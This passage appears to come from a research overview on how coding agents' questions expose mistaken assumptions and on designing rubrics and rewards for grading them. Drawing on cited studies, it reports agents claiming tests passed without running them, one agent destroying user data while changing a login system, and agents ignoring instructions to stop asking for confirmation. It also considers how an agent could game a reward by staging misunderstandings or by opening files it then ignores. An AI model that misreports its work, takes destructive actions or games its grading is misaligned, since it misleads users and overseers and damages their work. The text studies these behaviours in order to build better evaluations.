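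In 27% of the cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls and called that pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. If the agent had first asked how many items to load on each scroll, its question would have revealed the mistake before it built anything. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

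Another 12% of cases involved a wrong diagnosis of the project, such as blaming stale files for an error in the current code. The causes differed between the two groups:

- When the agent misread the developer's intent, the request was vague or incomplete in 44% of cases.
- When it misdiagnosed the project, it had acted before gathering enough information in 41% of cases.

This roughly matches the earlier distinction between the user's intent and discoverable facts. But the causes were hard to judge from the conversations. The two experts gave the same labels in only 65% of the cases they both examined, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels in 72%.

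The data also suggest that preventing a wrong edit with an early question usually saves the developer some rework and occasionally averts a serious loss. In 90.5% of cases, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Most of the rest caused damage that was easy to reverse, but 11 cases caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of those, an agent changed a login system in a way that destroyed existing user data.

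Agents rarely seem to correct themselves in these records. Among problems whose resolution appeared in the conversation, agents fixed 91% after the developer objected and 3% without an objection. The method exaggerates this contrast, because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected. This excludes mistakes that an agent caught first and those that a developer fixed by hand without comment.

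Questions can annoy users. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, and Tang and colleagues counted this as breaking an instruction. An evaluator who credits every useful question would miss this annoyance.

The *SWE-chat* sessions contain 8,601 uses of the tool for asking the user a question. Researchers could use records like these to measure how often questions reveal a mistaken assumption and whether users correct it. They could check whether each reply chose an option or corrected the assumption, and whether the project's files already contained the answer. Users' later objections would reveal some of the assumptions they hadn't corrected at first. The results would depend on graders agreeing about what each question assumed.

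## Human grading of transcripts and the design of rubrics

Graders need a rubric that explains how to identify what a question assumed. Two published rubrics cover clarifying questions in some detail, but neither has a rule for questions that rest on a false assumption. One of them covers part of the problem under another heading.

### What two rubrics tell graders

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that handle calls about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support. A judge model rates how efficiently each agent moved the call forward. It checks for needless tool calls, forgotten information, repetition and poor questions, and scores each 3 for no problem, 2 for one minor problem or 1 for a serious or repeated problem. The judge must cite evidence from the transcript for every score, even when it finds no problem.

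The judge's heading for poor questions covers both asking an overly broad question when the agent already knew enough to act and acting on an assumption instead of asking when the request was ambiguous. One vague question normally gets a 2, which still counts as a pass, while an assumption that nothing in the conversation supports can get a 1. A silent guess can therefore rate worse than a vague question, as most users would want. But the instructions also list a very vague question about a clear goal as a serious problem, so a judge could justify a 1 or a 2 for "Can you tell me more about the export?"

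The rubric comes closest to addressing questions that reveal a mistaken assumption in its treatment of forgotten information. The judge faults an agent that asks for details it would need only for an action the caller has ruled out. Suppose a caller says they don't want to cancel a flight, and the agent asks where to send the refund. The question shows that the agent believes the caller is cancelling, and the rating falls because the caller had already said otherwise, so the mistake was avoidable. If the caller's wishes were genuinely ambiguous, the judge should not fault a clarifying question, and the instructions make no exception for a question that assumes the wrong answer.

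Sometimes the judge has to work out why the agent asked a question. If an agent asks "What would you like to do?", the fault counts as forgotten information if it forgot the caller's goal, and as a poor question if it remembered. The two can look identical in a transcript. The choice matters little here because either fault lowers the rating, but graders face the same difficulty when they have to tell a false belief from clumsy wording.

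*HumanAgencyBench* tests chat assistants on requests that leave out something crucial. Every reply starts with 10 points. A reply that asks no clarifying question loses all 10, and one whose questions miss the most critical unknown loses 4. Replies also lose 3 points for confusing wording and 2 for failing to explain why the information matters.

Suppose a grader applied these deductions to the invoice task when both exporters are in use. "I assume you mean the PDF exporter, is that right?" addresses the critical unknown, so it would score 8 or 10, depending on whether the grader thinks it explains the reason for asking. "Should the discount go above or below the total on the PDF?" would score 4 or 6, because the placement is not the critical unknown. The grader would base that deduction on the question's topic, even if the user did want the PDF. A silent guess would score 0 whether it was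 right or wrong.

Other parts of the benchmark deal with false beliefs. An assistant loses 10 points for repeating a user's false statement as fact and 7 for ignoring it. It also loses 2 points if it bases advice on unfounded assumptions when a user asks for help with a major decision. But the benchmark doesn't deduct points when an assistant voices its own false belief in a question.

### How often graders agree

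*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns records of real agent sessions into tests. It cuts a session just before the agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them, and another model writes the next turn. Graders score that turn from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass. Two people independently scored 84 of these turns.

The two graders agreed on 81% of pass or fail decisions, which sounds good, but their kappa was only 0.31. The published percentages imply that both graders passed 6 turns, both failed 62, and they split on 16. Passes were rare, at one in six. Two people who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree on about 60.7 of the 84 turns. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the graders closed:

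kappa = (68 − 60.7) / (84 − 60.7) = 0.31.

Of the 22 turns that at least one grader passed, the graders agreed on only 6. The same could happen with revealing questions if few transcripts contain one. Graders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time, but may still disagree about which transcripts contain a revealing question.

The graders gave exactly the same score 46% of the time. Of their 35 complaints about the rubrics, 21 concerned unclear boundaries between adjacent scores. They still rated the rubrics highly, at 4.75 out of 5 on average, so a rubric can seem well written and still leave graders unsure whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem.

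A single score can also hide why a response failed. Min and colleagues tested nine models and found that 38% of the failed responses showed the undesirable behaviour, while another 57% avoided it but fell short of the rubric in some other way. A low score for a question that exposes a mistaken assumption would be just as hard to interpret, because the grader might have objected to the misunderstanding, the wording or the interruption.

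The next table compares agreement in three studies. The figures for *HumanAgencyBench* use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of graders.

| What people graded | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn in an agent session, pass or fail (Min and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Progress of a phone call, pass or fail (Bogavelli and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.66 |
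| Support for the user's agency, in points (*HumanAgencyBench*) | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Agreement between people was highest on the phone calls, but the two linguists who graded them first read assessments by three judge models, because graders found it hard to spot subtle failures in long transcripts without that help. The linguists would probably have agreed less on their own. The last row comes from 468 crowdworkers who graded 900 responses, with about five workers grading each response. It covers six kinds of behaviour, so agreement about clarifying questions alone could be higher or lower.

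In all three studies, the judge models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the judges are more accurate, because their scores may just vary less than those of one tired or hurried person. Their scores can still be consistently too high or too low. For example, Min and colleagues' panel of three judge models gave an average score of 2.46, while people averaged 1.68.

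### How certain and how serious

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had five people look for flaws in benchmarks, such as an answer left in a file that the agent could open. They graded each transcript on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a flaw |
| 1 | Possible flaw, but the evidence is inconclusive |
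| 2 | Clear flaw that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the evaluation |
| 3 | Clear flaw that affects whether agents pass or fail |

When a question seems to reveal a model's mistaken assumption, graders could give it a score of 1, since a transcript often hints at such an assumption without proving it. In one cybersecurity task, an agent used a website's secret key without first searching for it, apparently because it remembered the key from training. The human grader and both judge models gave this a 1.

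But the scale combines two questions. The steps from 0 to 2 depend on how strong the evidence is, and the step from 2 to 3 depends on how much the mistake mattered. A suspected mistake that could have deleted a customer's records would score 1, below a definite mistake with no consequences. An evaluator who wants to know both should ask about them separately.

Mohl and colleagues' graders discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus, usually a score of 1. The judge models often scored these cases higher. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.75 between judge models and people, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

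The lowest value was for broken tools. Commands fail often in agent transcripts, and a grader has to know the benchmark's design to tell a fault from an intended obstacle. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to install missing software themselves, but GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing software as a fault. To judge whether an agent could have avoided a mistake, a grader also has to know what the project's files contained and how many of them a competent agent would have read.

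### Mistakes that users don't mention

Grading only the misunderstandings that users corrected would take less effort but miss many others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

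Mistaken assumptions fit one of the most common patterns, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch. The assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither mentions the mismatch. For example, if an agent edits the PDF exporter and reports that it has added the discount, the mistake could go unnoticed until somebody opens the CSV.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. The newer models failed less often, and most of their failures again counted as invisible, but we can learn little about users from this because each test ended with the model's reply.

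Graders therefore need evidence of what the user wanted other than the user's reaction. Benchmark designers can write down the user's intent in advance. It may be impossible to recover from records of real sessions, and researchers who search those records for users' objections, as Tang and colleagues did, will undercount misunderstandings.

Potts and Sudhof also tested ways of making judgments more consistent. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read a transcript and decided whether it contained a failure, they agreed with a kappa of 0.62. In another version, models first tagged individual turns with specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and the two graders saw only a summary of the tags. Kappa rose to 0.84. Some of that increase is probably artificial, because both graders worked from the same summary. The summary would also omit what a question assumes, which matters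 most here, unless someone had included a tag for it.

### Whether graders mark down doubt

A question such as "I assume you mean the PDF exporter, is that right?" openly expresses doubt. If graders dislike doubt, they may mark the question down for its tone before they consider whether it helped.

People seem to dislike hedging when they choose between replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets in which annotators had picked the better of two texts and found a bias against hedged texts. The annotators did not favor emphatic language either, choosing plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. Reward models, which learn from such choices to predict people's preferences, had the same bias against hedging. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how language models express doubt, hedged statements have even received negative rewards.

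The bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to ones stated with uncertainty. A careful reader would prefer the uncertain answer, because it at least warns the user. A debiasing method reduced the problem in all the models. Judge models that grade against written criteria can have a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), judge models gave hedged job interview answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

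However, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found almost no such bias in people who were checking answers against a reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% normally and 87.0% when the answers contained hedges. Hedging swayed judge models more. The human results probably differ from the preference data because people matching a reply to a known answer have less reason to let tone influence them than annotators choosing the better of two replies. That favours giving graders the facts of the case and a narrow question instead of asking how good the agent's message was.

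None of these studies graded clarifying questions, so the size of any bias against them is unknown. A second bias could add to it, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that judge models favour vague responses more than human annotators do. A judge with both biases would underrate the candid question about the PDF exporter and overrate "Can you tell me more about the export?" In training, this would have much the same effect as penalising the model for revealing a mistake, even if the rubric contained no such penalty.

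Evaluators can test whether a judge is reacting to tone by writing each question in two versions, one hedged and one plain, with the same assumption in both, and checking whether the scores differ. They should vary the rubric's layout too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shift with the order of the criteria, the labels for the scores and the choice of reference answer. It recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest, labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and including an example that deserves full marks. The effect can be small. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the judge's scores agreed closely (an alpha of 0.90) when the deductions were listed in three different orders.

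### A rubric with five fields

The rubric below is an untested illustration. It splits the grade into five yes-or-no fields, each scored 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse.

- **Right assumption:** 1 if the user meant what the agent assumed.
- **No avoidable lapse:** 1 if nothing the agent skipped or forgot would have settled the matter.
- **Surfaced in time:** 1 if the user could see the assumption before the agent did anything costly to undo.
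- **Corrected:** 1 if the user's answer to the agent's question showed that the assumption was false.
- **Changed course:** 1 if the agent then acted on the correction.

The first two fields measure understanding. The other three measure repair, and graders fill them in only when the assumption was false.

In four versions of the invoice task, the user wants the CSV, the README lists the PDF exporter as retired, and the agent never opens the README. In the first three, the agent writes "edit the PDF exporter" in its to-do list, which graders can read but the user can't. In the fourth, it writes "edit the CSV exporter", although it has no particular reason to prefer the CSV.

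In the first version, the agent asks whether the discount should go above or below the total on the PDF, and the user replies, "I meant the CSV." In the second, the agent asks for more detail about the export, and the user happens to mention the CSV. In both, the agent then edits the right exporter. In the third and fourth versions, it edits the exporter on its list without asking.

| Field | Candid question | Vague question | Silent guess, fails | Silent guess, lucky |
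|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right assumption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No avoidable lapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surfaced in time | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Changed course | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| **Understanding** | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Repair** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None needed |
| **Finished work** | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

An outcome score treats the candid question, the vague question and the lucky guess alike, but the five fields distinguish them. The candid and vague questions differ only in whether the user could see the assumption, which is why the second repair depended on luck. If the user's reply had been less helpful, the agent might have edited the PDF exporter anyway and scored 0 for repair.

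The fields also show where a repair failed. Suppose the user overlooks the word "PDF" in the candid question and types "below". The repair score is 1 of 3 because the assumption surfaces in time, but the user doesn't correct it and the agent doesn't change course. The work fails, but the record shows that the agent gave the user a chance to prevent the failure.

Adding the five fields together would be a mistake, because the total would rank an agent that misread the task above one that understood it. The candid question would earn 3 points, the vague question 2, the lucky guess 1 and the failed guess 0. An agent that read the README and edited the CSV exporter would earn only 2, because it had nothing to repair. An agent trained on that total could raise its score by pretending to misunderstand.

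If the README didn't mention the retired exporter and both exporters were in use, no agent could have settled the matter by reading. The second field would then be 1 in every version. The candid question would score 1 of 2 for understanding, which is fair, but the lucky guess would score 2 of 2. The rubric can't detect luck in that case, so the evaluator would need the paired tasks described earlier.

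### Fields for measurement and fields for training

The first two fields can measure how well an agent understands its tasks, provided that graders fill them in for every transcript. Suppose two agents each make 20 false assumptions in 100 tasks, and the first agent's questions reveal 15 of them while the second's reveal 5. A grader who looked only at questions would report error rates of 15% and 5%, although the agents understand their tasks equally well. The third field shows how many of an agent's misunderstandings a user could have noticed in time.

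Most of the fields make poor training rewards. Under the earlier model of incentives, a large enough penalty for visible false assumptions encourages vague wording, and a large enough bonus for revealing them rewards staged mistakes. The fourth field depends on the user as much as on the agent, so a model could lose points because a simulated user was careless. The fifth is safe to use but mostly redundant, since an agent that ignores a correction usually delivers the wrong work and loses points for that.

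Part of the second field is more promising because graders can often check it from the agent's actions. For example, a program can check whether the agent opened the README before asking a question or editing anything. A deduction for skipping the README would apply to the candid question, the vague question and both silent guesses, so the agent couldn't avoid it by changing its wording.

The earlier example shows the difference. There, the assumption is right 70% of the time, wrong work scores 0, and a question costs 0.05.

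| What the agent does | Average score with no deduction | With 0.2 off for skipping the README |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Vague question | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Candid question | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The candid question still scores higher by the same margin. Reading the README first is now worthwhile whenever the burden of reading it is below 0.25. That threshold was 0.05 with no deduction and only 0.11 with a 0.2 deduction for revealing a mistake.

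An agent can avoid the deduction by opening the README and then ignoring it. The deduction would also be unfair in tasks where the README doesn't contain the answer, unless the evaluator decides in advance which files matter. If the list of files is long, the agent will learn to open all of them, at the user's expense. The deduction therefore works best for a few obvious sources, alongside a score for the finished work.

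### Where graders are likely to disagree

Graders will probably disagree most about which mistakes were avoidable. One grader may expect an agent to read the whole project before asking anything, while another may think the README is enough. Tang and colleagues' two experts, for example, often disagreed about what had caused a misunderstanding. An evaluator can prevent much of this disagreement by listing, before grading starts, the sources an agent is expected to check, so that all graders apply the same list even if some object to it.

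The first field will be hard to fill in when the agent's notes aren't available. Without the to-do list in the example, a grader who read "Can you tell me more about the export?" couldn't tell whether the agent had the PDF in mind. Graders should be able to leave the field blank, and when they fill it in, they should quote the words or action that shows the assumption. The evaluator should report the number of blanks. Otherwise, an agent that became vaguer during training would seem to be making fewer mistakes.

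Graders can disagree because of how a question is worded, even when the evidence is in the transcript. A hurried grader may read "Should the discount go above or below the total on the PDF?" as a sensible question about layout and miss the mistaken assumption behind it. Examples in the rubric would help, including a neutral question about the same topic that shouldn't count as exposing a mistaken assumption.

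The third field needs a rule for how much lost time or work matters. If the agent edits the PDF exporter in a scratch copy and then asks, the user has lost a little time but no work. The rule should also cover an agent that states its assumption and starts work immediately. The fourth field needs a rule for replies such as "No, not that one," which reject the assumption without naming the right exporter. The field for whether the agent changed course should be the easiest to grade, since the edited files usually show it.

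An evaluator should report agreement for each field separately, along with the underlying counts, because a single kappa for the whole rubric could hide a field on which agreement was close to chance. Measuring rare mistakes also requires many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that graders who notice 80% of flaws can rule out a rate above 5% if they find none in about 75 transcripts. Testing how well a judge model detects a flaw takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains the flaw, people would have to read around 1,000 to find that many.

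False alarms matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain an avoidable mistake, and graders catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 8.75% of all transcripts, and more than half of those flags would be wrong. A second grader who reviewed only the flagged transcripts could remove many of the false alarms with little extra work, but would not find the mistakes the first grader missed.
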